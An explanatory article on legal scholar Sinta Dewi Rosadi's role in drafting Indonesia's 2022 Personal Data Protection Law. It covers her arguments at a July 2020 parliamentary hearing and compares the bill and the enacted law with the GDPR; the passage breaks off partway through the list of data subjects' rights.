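# Sinta Dewi Rosadi on the drafting and content of Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law of 2022

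## Who is Sinta Dewi Rosadi, and what is Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law?

Sinta Dewi Rosadi is an Indonesian legal scholar of privacy and data protection and a professor at the Faculty of Law of Padjadjaran University in Bandung. Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law (the PDP Law, Law No. 27 of 2022) is the country's first comprehensive statute on how companies and public bodies may handle information about people. Rosadi worked on the bill from its early stages, and in July 2020 she advised the parliamentary committee considering it.

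### Career and writings

Rosadi's profile at The Conversation, a website for articles by academics, lists four laws she worked on as a drafter or resource person (an outside expert whom officials consult). They cover information technology, privacy and data protection, freedom of information, and "convergence" (the merging of telecommunications, broadcasting and the internet). *Sinta Dewi Rosadi (Dr)*, an undated International Institute of Communications profile written before she became a full professor, has nearly the same list, with telecommunications in place of convergence. Neither profile distinguishes the laws she helped write from those she only advised on. The institute's profile also mentions joint research with the campaign group Privacy International and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, and membership of the United Nations Privacy Advisory Group.

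She has also chaired her faculty's Cyber Law Centre, and still held that post in September 2023, when *UU PDP Proses Transisi, Pakar Ingatkan Mitigasi Kegagalan Perlindungan Data Pribadi* (Fajardin, 2023) reported on a seminar where she spoke. The faculty's more recent page, Universitas Padjadjaran's *Center for Cyber Law and Digital Transformation Studies*, lists Tasya Safiranita as head and Rosadi as a member.

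Her publications appear under several forms of her name. In 2009 she published a book, as Shinta Dewi, on the privacy of personal information in e-commerce under international law. *Cyber Law: Aspek Data Privasi Menurut Hukum Internasional, Regional, dan Nasional* ("Cyber law: aspects of data privacy in international, regional and national law") followed in 2015. A bibliography by Putra at Airlangga University lists both. Sinar Grafika published her commentary on the PDP Law, *Pembahasan UU Pelindungan Data Pribadi (UU RI No. 27 Tahun 2022)*, in 2023. Law students who cite the commentary include Maryanti (2026), in *Pertanggungjawaban Perdata Badan Publik atas Kebocoran Data Pribadi Warga Negara*, a thesis on the civil liability of public bodies for data leaks, and Rozi, at Diponegoro University.

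Many of her articles from before 2020 concern the weakness of the existing rules. In the conference paper *Data Privacy*, Dewi (2013) attributed the lack of specific regulation to culture and to poor understanding among officials, companies and individuals. In *Indonesia issues draft Ministerial Regulation on Data Protection*, Rosadi (2015) reported that no specific rules protected users' data privacy, although apps were asking for addresses, phone numbers and credit card numbers. In *Konsep Perlindungan Hukum atas Privasi dan Data Pribadi*, Rosadi (2016) addressed the same gap in cloud computing. She also wrote in the 2013 paper, and again in almost the same words in *Protecting Privacy On Personal Data In Digital Economic Era* (Rosadi, 2018), that Indonesians had become more aware of their privacy over the previous five years.

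In her later work, she writes about the bill and the law. Victoria University's *Rosadi, Sinta Dewi*, which lists her work with colleagues there, includes a 2023 article on whether the 2020 bill met the needs of the digital economy. *Peran Lembaga Pengawas dalam Memberikan Pelindungan Data Pribadi Anak* (Putri, Rosadi and Rubiati, 2025) compares how the enacted law and South Korea's law protect children's data.

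### What a data protection law regulates

A data protection law sets conditions on how organisations handle information about identifiable people. It does not forbid them to hold this information. Most of its rules cover who may collect it, for what purpose, how long they may keep it, and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

Suppose a woman in Surabaya orders shoes from an online shop and enters her name, address, phone number and card details. The shop keeps its order records on servers it rents from a cloud provider. The woman is the data subject, the living person whom the data describe. The shop is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. The cloud provider is a processor because it stores the records on the shop's behalf and doesn't decide what they are used for.

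For each use of the data the shop needs a legal basis, a ground without which it may not process them at all. The think tank Future of Privacy Forum, in *Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Bill*, lists the six grounds in Article 20 of the PDP Law, and most of them fit the shop easily:

- To deliver the shoes, the shop must use her address. The ground is its contract with her.
- If tax law obliges the shop to keep invoices, the ground is a legal duty.
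- For a promotional newsletter the shop would normally ask for her consent.
- Checking orders for fraud could rest on the shop's legitimate interest, provided that the shop weighs that interest against her rights.

The other two grounds are protecting a person's vital interests, as when a hospital treats an unconscious patient, and carrying out a task in the public interest or under legal authority. None of the six grounds ranks above another, so the shop does not need to ask for consent at every step.

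Under the PDP Law, the shop, as controller, is responsible for what the cloud provider, as processor, does within their agreement. If the provider used the addresses for its own advertising, it would be acting outside the agreement and would itself be responsible. The provider would also need the shop's written consent before bringing in another processor, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes.

Rosadi described the field in much the same way to Commission I, the House of Representatives committee that handled the bill, at a hearing on 1 July 2020. The House's official transcript (DPR RI, 2020) is in Indonesian and contains transcription errors. All wording from it here is translated. She told the members that such a law regulates a process, and that nobody may process personal data without a legal basis. She added that the duties fall on institutions, including the government as well as business.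 In her example, a ministry may use citizens' data to provide a public service but may not pass them to a company for direct marketing.

### Privacy and personal data

At the same hearing, Rosadi called privacy the "genus" and personal data one form of it. She listed the other forms as privacy of the body, privacy of communications, and privacy of territory, which she said the colonial-era civil code already protects. A neighbour who peers through a window, for example, invades someone's privacy without any controller processing data. Edmon Makarim, another legal scholar at the hearing, considered advertisements forced onto a web page a privacy problem rather than a data protection problem.

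In the opening chapter of her 2015 book, which the university's library presents as *Abstrak Buku Cyber Law Aspek Data Privasi Menurut Hukum International* (2016), she explains the distinction more fully. She treats privacy as the broader and more abstract idea, which can mean freedom from interference, limited access to a person, or control over information about oneself. Personal data protection is the specific body of law on how others collect, record, store, exploit and spread personal data. She writes that people often treat the two as the same, and that around 2010 some international privacy scholars began to join them under the term "data privacy", which she adopted for the book as *data privasi*.

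At the 2023 seminar, Fajardin reported, she again preferred the term "data privacy", this time because personal data fall within it. In the book, she had explained the term slightly differently, as a merger of two overlapping ideas. The title of the 2022 statute refers to personal data but not to privacy.

Even so, the law defines personal data broadly, as any data that identify a person or could do so, directly or indirectly, alone or combined with other data. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the official explanatory notes count mobile phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on a network) as personal data.

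### The rules before 2022

Indonesia already had rules on data protection before it passed the Personal Data Protection Law in 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum counts more than 30 laws and regulations with such provisions. Universitas Indonesia's *UU Perlindungan Data Pribadi dan Tantangan Implementasinya* names several, including the Human Rights Law of 1999 and the Public Information Disclosure Law of 2008. Makarim traced the first use of the term "personal data" in Indonesian legislation to the official notes on the 1999 law, where it appears in a provision against making people objects of research without their consent.

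The most important of the older provisions was Article 26 of the Electronic Information and Transactions Law of 2008. It generally required a person's consent to use their personal data through electronic media. The accompanying notes, as Makarim summarised them, describe a personal right to enjoy a private life free of interference, to communicate without being spied on, and to monitor access to information about oneself. Rosadi told the committee that she and other academics had proposed the article. She conceded that people thought it too short, but argued that without it the later government regulations would have had no legal basis.

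Those regulations filled in some of the detail. Government Regulation 82/2012 covered the operation of electronic systems and transactions, and Government Regulation 71/2019 replaced it. Government Regulation 80/2019, made under the Trade Law, covers e-commerce. Makarim complained to the committee that the two 2019 regulations attach different consequences to the same wrong. He said that if the shoe shop misused its customer's data, the only administrative sanction under Regulation 71 would be to remove its system from the official register. Under Regulation 80, the customer could report the shop, have it blacklisted and then ask Kominfo, the communications ministry, to block it. He also objected to Article 58 of Regulation 80, which treats personal data as the property of "the person or business concerned" and, read literally, could make the shop a co-owner of its customer's address.

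Makarim also complained that, since a 2016 amendment to the Electronic Information and Transactions Law, a person who wanted data erased had to obtain a court order. He gave the example of someone who gives up a phone number that stays linked to their national identity number. If a fraudster then uses the phone number, the trail leads to its previous owner.

Neither scholar claimed that the patchwork left Indonesians without protection. Makarim recalled that a United Nations study (probably by the trade and development agency UNCTAD, though the transcript garbles the name) found none in Indonesia in 2013. By 2015 the country was on the list, because the researchers had come to understand that its rules are spread over different levels of legislation. Rosadi said that protection existed but fell short, and that the rules in force contained only one principle, consent, while the bill had eight.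 Her count seems too harsh on Regulation 80, since Makarim said at the same hearing that the regulation drew on the privacy principles of APEC, the Asia-Pacific economic forum.

Her own research supports the wider point better than the count does. Rosadi (2017), in *Prinsip-Prinsip Perlindungan Data Pribadi Nasabah Kartu Kredit Menurut Ketentuan Nasional dan Implementasinya*, described a trade in credit card customers' data without their consent, which continued even though the amended electronic transactions law and a 2005 central bank regulation already covered the matter. In 2016 Kominfo added a regulation on personal data in electronic systems. Ash Shiddiq, Rosadi and Permata (2019) later examined its effectiveness in *The Effectiveness of the Minister of Communication and Informatics Regulation*.

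### The PDP Law in outline

The House of Representatives passed the PDP Law on 20 September 2022. It came into force on 17 October 2022 with the president's assent. Organisations had until October 2024 to adjust, but the criminal provisions applied immediately.

The law binds individuals, companies, public bodies and international organisations. Non-governmental organisations can count as public bodies if some of their money comes from the state. The law also applies to processing abroad that has legal consequences in Indonesia or for Indonesian citizens outside the country, a scope the Future of Privacy Forum considers wider than that of most such laws. Some duties do not apply where the processing serves defence, law enforcement, state administration or the supervision of the financial system. The Forum's detailed account limits the exemption for financial services to activities "carried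 out in the context of state administration", although its summary describes a broad exemption for the sector. An ordinary bank would therefore not be exempt simply because it provides financial services.

The law opens with definitions, scope and guiding principles, such as legal certainty, balance and accountability. Article 4 then divides personal data into two classes. "Specific" data could do greater harm if misused: health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal financial data. "General" data include a person's name, gender, citizenship, religion and marital status. In the shoe shop example, the customer's name is general and her card details are specific, so the shop has to take more care with the card details.

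The law then sets out the rights of data subjects and the rules on processing, including one on cameras and facial recognition in public places. The longest part covers the duties of controllers and processors, starting at Article 20 with the six legal bases. Further provisions cover transfers abroad, administrative and criminal penalties, and a supervisory authority whose design the law largely left to later rules.

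### The GDPR as the usual comparison

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's law on personal data. The EU adopted it in 2016, and it has applied in all member states (then 28) since May 2018. It covers companies and most public bodies under one set of rules and gives individuals rights against both. Independent authorities enforce it.

The GDPR's influence outside Europe has practical causes. Makarim pointed out to the committee that an Indonesian e-commerce firm that stores Europeans' data can face sanctions under the GDPR, even though Indonesia never signed up to it. The EU also restricts the transfer of personal data to countries whose protection it does not consider adequate, which gives other governments a reason to bring their laws closer to its own. Rosadi said at the hearing that many countries had adopted the GDPR's approach of regulating the state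 and private business together.

However, she called the Indonesian bill a "mix and match" of the GDPR and other international instruments. Makarim wanted it to depart further from the GDPR. He urged the committee to borrow from the United States as well, where, he said, outside professionals check whether a company's privacy statement is true.

The enacted text is close to the GDPR in its basic structure, with near equivalents for the definition of personal data, the split between controller and processor, and the six legal bases. However, the Future of Privacy Forum found no explicit principle of data minimisation (collecting no more than the purpose requires) and no principle of fairness, both of which the GDPR has. The two laws also classify sensitive data differently. The Indonesian law treats data about religious belief as general, although the GDPR gives it special protection, and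 treats financial data as specific, although the GDPR has no special category for it.

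## What did she do in the drafting, and how did she argue for a law?

### When the drafting began

At the hearing of 1 July 2020, Rosadi and Makarim gave the committee different dates for the start of the work. Rosadi dated it to 2000, when she and other academics were drafting what became the Electronic Information and Transactions Law. She said the government had no real vision for data protection at the time, so the law covered it in a single article, the consent rule in Article 26. Work on a separate law started in 2012, when Kominfo began the academic draft, a study that accompanies an Indonesian bill and sets out the reasons for it. By her account, the project went through three ministers before it reached parliament and became a priority only after "the Facebook case", presumably the 2018 scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested the data of tens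 of millions of Facebook users.

Makarim dated the bill to 2008–2010. According to the DPR RI transcript, he credited the idea to a legal adviser at the ministry for state administration, whom Rosadi helped. The attempt failed at that ministry and the project moved to Kominfo, where one directorate later passed it to another.

The two accounts are fairly consistent if Rosadi was dating the idea and Makarim the first attempt at a separate bill. She did offer her date as a correction, but she was correcting 2012, which he had not given as the start in his recorded remarks. Makarim was well placed to know, since his slides in the committee's archive, *Pelindungan Privacy dan Personal Data* (2021), list a post as legal adviser at the communications ministry from January 2008 to December 2009. He also links the electronic transactions law to a 1999 project at his university, which makes her date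 of 2000 plausible. He told the committee that the bill originated before 2016, though IndonesiaSatu's *RUU PDP Segera Disahkan* (2022) still gave that year.

It is less clear how much of the academic draft Rosadi wrote. At the 2023 seminar that Fajardin covered, she said that "we" had noticed while drafting it that African countries with low internet use, and several of Indonesia's neighbours, already had such laws. By her own account, then, she was part of the group that worked on the draft, but "we" could include people who wrote chapters and people who only advised them. Her profile at The Conversation is just as unclear about her role, and none of these accounts names the people who wrote the draft. Makarim, a colleague, also said that she was involved, and at an earlier stage than the one she described.

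An undated version of the bill, Pemerintah Indonesia's *Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia tentang Perlindungan Data Pribadi*, contains a further, faint hint of her role in the drafting. Its first recital concerns "privacy over personal data" and cites international, regional and national law. Her 2015 book has nearly the same trio in its subtitle, and she used the phrase "privacy over personal data" at the hearing. This doesn't show that she wrote the recital, since anyone who knew the literature could have chosen those words. In the version that went to parliament, Pemerintah Indonesia's *Rancangan Undang-Undang Republik Indonesia tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), the first two recitals instead present data protection as a human right and part of the protection of the self, without using the word "privacy".

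The later dates are more certain. On 30 December 2019 the communications minister, Johnny G. Plate, said that the draft was finished and needed only the president's letter, as Djawanews reported in *Draf RUU Perlindungan Data Pribadi Telah Selesai* (2019). The president sent the bill to the House on 24 January 2020. House leaders gave it to Commission I on 3 February, and Plate presented it there on 25 February.

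The committee then heard experts before it debated the text. DPR RI's *Risalah Rapat Panitia Kerja RUU tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2024) shows that it was still going through the list of issues with the government in a closed session in January 2021. The committee's chair, Meutya Hafid, did not announce that the two sides had settled every item until July 2022, two months before the House passed the law. She told IndonesiaSatu that they had differed sharply on some of the items.

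### The hearing of 1 July 2020

The hearing was open to the public and lasted from 10:30 to 14:10. Five experts spoke, each on an assigned subject. Agus Sudibyo spoke on the position of the media, and Makarim on the concept of data protection. Nonot Harsono, who had a technical background and long experience at the regulator, addressed users' trust and financial data. Sih Yuliana Wahyuningtyas compared the bill with laws abroad.

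Rosadi spoke about *politik hukum*, roughly "legal policy", which she defined, following the legal scholar Padmo Wahyono, as what the government wants to achieve through law, and how and when it means to achieve it. She warned the members that her talk would be more normative than the two before it. She spent most of it arguing for having a law at all, and made only a few remarks on particular provisions.

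She began by arguing that Indonesia had already chosen to protect privacy as a matter of policy. The constitution and several statutes recognised the interest in privacy, and the Constitutional Court had called it an important part of a modern state under the rule of law. The national development plan for 2005–2025 promised to keep personal data secure and confidential. She considered this protection a key to the digital economy because people won't use systems they don't trust. But Indonesia had no single statute on the matter.

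This is a good argument against the view that data protection had no place in Indonesian law. It does much less to show what the statute should contain, because a government could promise confidentiality and still choose a far weaker law than the GDPR.

The constitutional basis was also less clear than she suggested. Pemerintah Indonesia's *Penjelasan Pemerintah Mengenai Rancangan Undang-Undang tentang Pelindungan Data Pribadi* (2020), the statement that Plate read to the committee in February, relied on two articles. Article 28G protects a person's self, family, honour, dignity and the property "under their control". Article 28H protects private property. Makarim pointed out that, read literally, the words "under their control" would protect someone who had merely downloaded another person's data. He wanted the law to treat the person the data describe as the owner, whoever holds the data.

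Rosadi called privacy a basic right under human rights instruments, so her argument does not depend on whether anyone can own data.

### A right without institutions

Some Indonesians objected that privacy is a Western value with no roots in their society. Rosadi told the members that this debate was over. She cited a finding by Graham Greenleaf, an Australian scholar of data privacy laws, that privacy and personal data are not well rooted in Asian societies. Her own interpretation was that the value existed but lacked institutions.

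She argued that privacy was not a foreign idea in Indonesia, though many people assumed it was because Indonesian has no native word for it, only the borrowed *privasi*. She cited a book by an early advocate of information privacy which said that people in Bali already knew the concept, and she added that it exists in every religion.

One island and a general remark about religions are weak evidence for a claim about the whole country. Her position had also changed. In 2013 she had named culture as one reason Indonesia lacked specific rules. The two statements are compatible if "culture" in the earlier paper meant that people were not in the habit of protecting privacy, rather than that they did not value it, but she did not explain this at the hearing.

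Indonesia was obliged by treaty to protect privacy, whatever the history of the word, so the bill did not need the Balinese example. The country had ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, and Rosadi described that treaty as the main foundation of data protection laws around the world.

### Why the state should step in

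She next argued from the idea that Indonesia is a welfare state. She contrasted it with the United States, where privacy is an individual right and protecting it is up to the individual. She suggested that most Americans are perhaps aware of their rights and may read a platform's privacy policy, click if they understand it and otherwise stay away. Indonesians were different, she argued, so the state had to intervene on their behalf.

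She gave no evidence for her claim about the United States, which she qualified with "perhaps". Her claim about Indonesia has some support. Darmawan, Kusumaningtyas and colleagues (2022), in *Persepsi Masyarakat Indonesia Terhadap Pelindungan Data Pribadi*, describe digital literacy there as uneven, and the government had blamed many abuses on people's low awareness of their data. But Rosadi had written in 2018 that awareness was growing.

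Two of the other experts gave the committee a better reason for intervention, which doesn't depend on comparing nations. Makarim, a professor of the subject, admitted that he doesn't read the terms when he opens Gmail. Wahyuningtyas said that most people are too lazy to read privacy policies, and described the situation of those who do. If a transport app reserves the right to pass its customers' data to affiliates for marketing, a customer who likes the service but objects to that clause must accept everything or leave. Reading the policy doesn't help her, because she has nobody to negotiate with. If that is the problem, a law is as useful to well-informed users as to the ones Rosadi had in mind.

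She thought intervention would be hard to design because the law had to protect people while letting businesses keep running and the government keep the data it needed for public services. She called this balance "homework" for everyone involved and said the difficulty lay in the detailed provisions.

### Can a statute change habits?

Rosadi expected the law to change how Indonesians think about their data, though she said that a statute could not solve every problem and that other measures had to accompany it. The second recital of the 2020 bill also lists raising public awareness among the bill's aims.

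She cited the Electronic Information and Transactions Law as a precedent. She said people had freely spread harmful material online before that law, but afterwards, despite its weaknesses, they took more care over what they shared and how they expressed opinions, to avoid breaking the rules on defamation.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. People who fear a defamation case have a reason to watch their words, but a data protection law mostly puts duties on organisations. It gives everyone else rights that they must know about and choose to use. Fear of punishment might well change how companies behave, but that depends on enforcement, as her 2017 study of credit card customers' data suggests.

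Recent data leaks gave her more concrete grounds for urgency. She told the committee that leaks had come to light over the previous three years at the airline Malindo and the online marketplaces Bukalapak and Tokopedia. She also listed the websites of the election commission and the police. The police had denied a leak, and she complained that the public lacked the information to judge the denial. Data on Covid-19 patients had reportedly just appeared for sale on the dark web, though she noted that neither Kominfo nor the health ministry had confirmed it. She expected more such cases because so much of life was moving online in the pandemic.

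### The 132 countries

Rosadi told the committee that 132 countries had data protection laws, 27 of them in Africa, a number that had surprised her. At an international event, she had asked people from the region why countries such as Angola, with slow internet and little e-commerce, had passed such laws before Indonesia. They answered that data were the business of the future and that they were moving towards it. She concluded that the argument about Western and Eastern values hadn't troubled them.

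The Indonesian government had used the same total in February and credited it to Greenleaf's tables of January 2019, so the count was about eighteen months old at the time of the hearing. As Rosadi herself mentioned, the 132 countries already included Indonesia because of an existing regulation. The total is therefore not evidence that 132 countries had something Indonesia lacked. According to Fajardin, Rosadi said in 2023 that Indonesia had become the 166th country with such a law. Both figures can be right only if the two counts used different criteria.

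The laws counted in a total like this also differ widely. The government listed Malaysia, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand as neighbours with dedicated statutes, but Wahyuningtyas explained at the hearing that Malaysia's applies only to commercial activity and that Singapore's leaves public bodies to separate rules. Rosadi wanted a law that binds the state as well as business, so Malaysia and Singapore were poor examples on that point.

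She acknowledged that the laws vary, but argued that their principles had converged enough to speak of international harmonisation, and that Indonesia should join in. This point is more useful than the total, because an Indonesian company that deals with several countries gains from similar rules even where the statutes differ in detail.

### Following the GDPR, up to a point

The GDPR seemed to be driving the convergence of the principles. Rosadi said that several countries had amended their laws to match it. She said that most of those that had legislated by 2018 had "married" its principles to those of other international instruments, and almost all had adopted accountability, the duty of governments and companies to answer for the data in their systems. A month earlier, she said, Singapore had announced in a policy paper that it would move closer to the GDPR.

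Rosadi did not list the sources of the "mix and match" she saw in the Indonesian bill. The guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, were probably one of them. Makarim counted eight principles in those guidelines, the same number Rosadi counted in the bill, though neither drew the connection.

The sources a country might "mix and match" are closely related. Wahyuningtyas called the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention the "mother" of the GDPR. The Council later revised the convention to fit the GDPR, which she described as the mother learning from her child.

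According to Makarim, Rosadi was once slower to take up the European model. He recalled urging her to follow the GDPR while the Indonesian bill was being prepared, before the regulation existed. She replied that it was still a long way off. The Europeans finished while Indonesian officials were still arguing over whether their country needed a law. Makarim told the story right after giving the dates 2008–2010, but the conversation probably took place later, since the European Commission did not publish its proposal until January 2012. Rosadi spoke next and did not comment on the story. If he remembered correctly, she misjudged the timing rather than rejecting the model.

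Makarim himself did not want Indonesia to copy it. He argued that a developing country should combine the American and European approaches. In his account, Americans ask whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and largely leave it to that person to assert it. Europeans start from the data, which they treat as a strategic asset, and have public authorities guard it because they fear abuse by the state as well as by companies.

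He said that a company's privacy statement is only a sales brochure without the outside checks he wanted to borrow from the United States. Once a law firm or management consultancy has examined the statement, he argued, it becomes more like a prospectus that people can rely on. The idea is less foreign to the European model than he implied, since the GDPR also provides for certification by accredited bodies.

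His other proposal, which had no American source, was for the Attorney General's Office to act as the state's lawyer and demand the deletion of Indonesians' data abroad. He thought it unfair that Europe refuses to send its citizens' data to countries with weak protection but doesn't guarantee that it won't process the data of people in those countries.

### Who would bear the cost?

Sudibyo accepted the GDPR as an imperfect model, but he worried about who would be ready for it. The large American platforms had opposed the regulation while the EU was debating it, but he thought they were only buying time. Once it passed, they had the money, staff and technology to comply, while European media companies and banks did not and were badly hurt. The Indonesian bill came close to the same standard, so he feared that a law aimed at Google and Facebook would mainly hurt Indonesian firms.

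He cited one publication for this, whose name is garbled in the transcript, and gave no figures. The mechanism is still plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it burdens small companies more.

Harsono raised a similar worry from the technical side. He said platforms and the makers of phone operating systems collect most of the data, while Indonesian network operators merely carry the traffic. Yet the operators are the ones an Indonesian judge can reach, and the judge might punish them as accomplices and even close them down. The operators' association, ATSI (2020), was milder in its slides for the House. It welcomed the bill in principle, raised several concerns and said its members already followed data protection principles under existing laws.

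Rosadi answered the business objection by saying that people need not see the law as an obstacle to innovation, and that business could carry on within limits and with people's consent. She agreed with Makarim that lawyers should stop apologising for lagging behind technology, and that technology should also adapt to the law. Together with her point about trust, this is a fair reply to anyone who thinks data protection and commerce are incompatible. But Sudibyo, who supported the bill, was asking how the burden would fall between foreign giants and domestic firms, and she did not address that question in her recorded remarks.

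As a remedy, Sudibyo wanted the government to use the planned two-year transition to prepare Indonesian companies, and both he and Makarim favoured exempting the smallest businesses. Makarim's example was a seller of *jamu*, traditional herbal drinks, who keeps customers' numbers in a phone. Christina Aryani, a committee member from the Golkar party, warned that a larger institution could approach many exempt traders and pool their customers' data, and that the law would be unable to reach them.

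## Which rights, duties and penalties did she argue for, and what did the law adopt?

The bill before the committee had 72 articles. Harsono thought this was few compared with the GDPR's 99, and he complained that too many of them referred to other legislation on matters this law should settle. In the DPR RI transcript, Rosadi comments on only a few of the bill's rules: legal bases, limits on processing, the duties of the state, data leaks and, briefly, fines.

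### A legal basis for every use

The bill and the enacted law both contain Rosadi's main principle, the need for a legal basis, but they treat consent differently. Article 18 of Pemerintah Indonesia's 2020 bill made consent the general requirement, with six exceptions. Article 20 of the law lists consent as one of six legal bases, as Article 6 of the GDPR does.

The difference could matter in a dispute, because courts tend to read exceptions narrowly. A shoe shop that checked orders for fraud without asking its customers would have relied on an exception under the bill, but the law recognizes its legitimate interest as a ground in its own right.

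The bill also used the same term, *kepentingan yang sah* ("legitimate interests"), for two separate grounds, vital interests and legitimate interests. Makarim warned that the two have different legal consequences. Only a controller that relies on a legitimate interest has to weigh it against the data subject's rights. The Future of Privacy Forum lists the two as separate grounds in the enacted law.

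Rosadi did not discuss how the grounds should relate to each other. She first spoke of a legal basis in general, but later said that businesses could not process data without consent. Taken literally, this is stricter than the bill, the law or the GDPR. She said it while arguing that data protection need not block innovation, so she may have used "consent" as shorthand for any legal basis.

### Purpose, quantity and the eight principles

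Near the end of her talk, Rosadi said that the international conventions on personal data differ, but all require whoever processes data to use as little of it as possible and only for the intended purpose.

The eight principles she counted are in Article 17 of the bill. They require a controller to:

- collect data in a limited, specific, lawful, proper and transparent way
- process them only for their purpose
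- guarantee the data subject's rights
- keep the data accurate, complete and up to date
- protect them against unauthorised access, misuse and loss
- tell people about the purpose, the processing and any failure to protect the data
- delete or destroy the data when the retention period ends or the data subject asks, unless other legislation provides otherwise
- act responsibly and be able to prove it.

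Consent is not one of the eight principles, so when Rosadi contrasts them with the older rules' single principle, she is comparing two kinds of rule. Consent determines whether a controller may process data, and the principles govern how. Her criticism of the older rules is therefore stronger than the count suggests. Once a customer had agreed, a rule about consent alone did little to regulate how long the shop could keep her card number or how well it had to protect it.

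The law keeps these principles in Article 16 and also makes several of them separate duties. Article 27, for example, requires controllers to process data in a limited and specific way, whereas the bill applied those words only to collection.

The law follows Rosadi less closely on how much data may be collected. The Forum finds its closest equivalent to data minimisation in the words "limited" and "specific". The GDPR is stricter, requiring data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. An Indonesian shoe shop could argue that its request for a date of birth is limited and specific even if it doesn't need the date, but that argument would fail in the EU.

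The bill required data collection to be *patut* ("proper" or "fitting"), which is close to the GDPR's principle of fairness, but the word seems to be missing from the law. Its absence would explain why the Forum found no fairness principle there.

### Which data count?

Harsono objected mainly to Article 3 of the bill, which listed the types of personal data. He told the committee that the most valuable data now describe what people do online, such as what they watch and buy, which hotels they choose and whom they call. The list included none of this. Sudibyo agreed and proposed adding patterns of consumption, physical movements and search history.

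Aryani asked Harsono whether the bill's dimensions of personal data were enough, given that its general definition also covered anything that could identify a person. He replied that under Article 3, anything outside the listed dimensions did not count.

He was probably too pessimistic. The bill's list included data that identify someone when combined with other data, which would cover a viewing history linked to a named account. But the list did not explicitly include behaviour, and the law only partly fixes this. The law's explanatory notes add IP addresses to the bill's one example, mobile numbers. The law also describes profiling as covering a person's preferences, interests, behaviour, location and movements, but it does so in connection with automated decisions, not in the list of data types.

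The list of specific data, which need more care, became shorter. The bill included sexual life or orientation and political views, both of which the GDPR gives special protection, but the Forum lists neither among the enacted law's categories.

Wahyuningtyas had wanted the law to ban the processing of sensitive data, with a list of exceptions, as the GDPR does. The Indonesian law instead applies the same six legal bases to specific and general data, and adds safeguards such as a mandatory impact assessment. Rosadi gives no view on any of these lists in the transcript.

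### Duties on the state as well as business

Rosadi's emphasis on the duties of institutions shows in the layout of the enacted law. The Republic of Indonesia's *Law Number 27 of 2022 on Personal Data Protection* (2022) devotes Articles 19 to 54 to the duties of controllers and processors, but only Articles 5 to 15 to the rights of data subjects.

Public bodies were controllers under the bill and still are under the law. At the hearing, Farah Putri Nahlia, a committee member from the PAN party, asked what happens when one of them breaks the rules. The bill's criminal provisions applied to "every person", which it defined as individuals and corporations, so they did not cover a ministry itself.

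Wahyuningtyas confirmed the gap and suggested either a fine alone or prison for whoever gave the order. Makarim thought that an official who misused a lawful power would probably face only disciplinary measures. Rosadi answered Nahlia's question about Japan and the EU but not this one.

The enacted law doesn't resolve well how to fine public bodies. Its administrative fine is a share of annual revenue or sales, which suits a company better than a ministry. The GDPR has no uniform rule either, since it lets each member state decide whether to fine its public authorities.

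The exemptions weaken the state's duties further. Under Article 50 of the law, a controller acting for an exempt purpose may be excused from giving access to data, correcting errors or keeping data confidential. State administration is one of these purposes, and according to the Forum it includes population records, social security, tax, customs and licensing, databases most Indonesians cannot avoid. Controllers acting for an exempt purpose must still have a legal basis and secure the data.

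The law requires more than the bill did for large or risky processing. Wahyuningtyas had hoped for a compulsory privacy impact assessment, in which the controller works out the risks before processing data. The bill mentioned such assessments only among the tasks of a data protection officer, who oversees an organisation's compliance. Article 34 of the law requires them for high-risk processing, such as the use of specific data, large-scale monitoring or new technology. Controllers must also record all their processing, a duty the Forum considers broader than those in other countries' laws.

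The rule on who must appoint a data protection officer has a drafting problem. The bill listed three situations joined by "and": processing for public services, regular large-scale monitoring, and large-scale processing of specific or criminal data. The GDPR uses "or" in a similar list. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Summary of Decision for Case Number 151/PUU-XXII/2024* covers a challenge by citizens who argued that the "and" in Article 53 of the law narrowed the duty to appoint an officer.

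### Data leaks

Rosadi told the committee that the bill perhaps had no articles on data leaks yet, and that it should make the controller responsible for leaks. She said the bill covered only illegal acts such as selling data for direct marketing.

She was mistaken about this. Article 40 of the bill required the controller to notify the data subject and the minister in writing within three days of a "failure of personal data protection". The notice had to say which data were exposed, when and how, and what the controller was doing about it. In certain cases the controller also had to inform the public. Article 50 set administrative sanctions for violating these duties, and other articles required controllers to keep data secure. Rosadi may have missed Article 40 because it does not use the ordinary word for a leak, *kebocoran*, or she may have had an earlier draft in mind.

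Wahyuningtyas described the bill more accurately. She said that it set out what controllers had to do after a security failure but left out processors. Article 44 extended seven of the controller's duties to processors, including security and record-keeping but not notification. She also pointed out that the only sanction for a leak was administrative and that the bill specified no amount.

Article 46 of the law keeps the three-day deadline and the contents of the notice but replaces the minister with the supervisory authority. Article 52 extends the same seven duties to processors as the bill did, so the gap she identified remains.

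Article 46 does not require a processor, such as the shoe shop's cloud provider, to tell anyone about a breach. If the provider finds an intruder on its servers on Monday and tells the shop on Friday, it may face sanctions for poor security, but the delay does not breach Article 46. The shop has to require prompt notice in its contract. The GDPR, by contrast, requires a processor to inform the controller without undue delay once it knows of a breach.

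In other respects the Indonesian duty is wider than the European one. The GDPR requires a controller to notify the authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk, and to notify the people themselves only if the risk is high. The Forum describes no such thresholds in Article 46, so even a minor leak seems to require written notice to everyone concerned. Neither the bill nor the Forum's account specifies when the three days begin, which matters because controllers often discover leaks long after they happen.

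A public body acting within the exemptions must notify the authority of a leak but need not tell the data subjects. If data from a criminal investigation leaked, the people concerned might not be told, so the law may not fix the lack of information that Rosadi complained of in the police case.

### The rights of data subjects

The transcript contains no comments by Rosadi on the individual rights. The enacted law has nine:

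- Article 5: to know who is asking for the data, on what legal ground and for what purpose, and who is accountable
- Article 6: to complete, update and correct the data
- Article 7: to see the data and obtain a copy, usually free of charge
- Article 8: to end the processing and have the data deleted or destroyed
- Article 9: to withdraw consent
- Article 10: to object to decisions based solely on automated processing
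- Article 11: to delay or restrict processing
- Article 12: to sue and receive compensation
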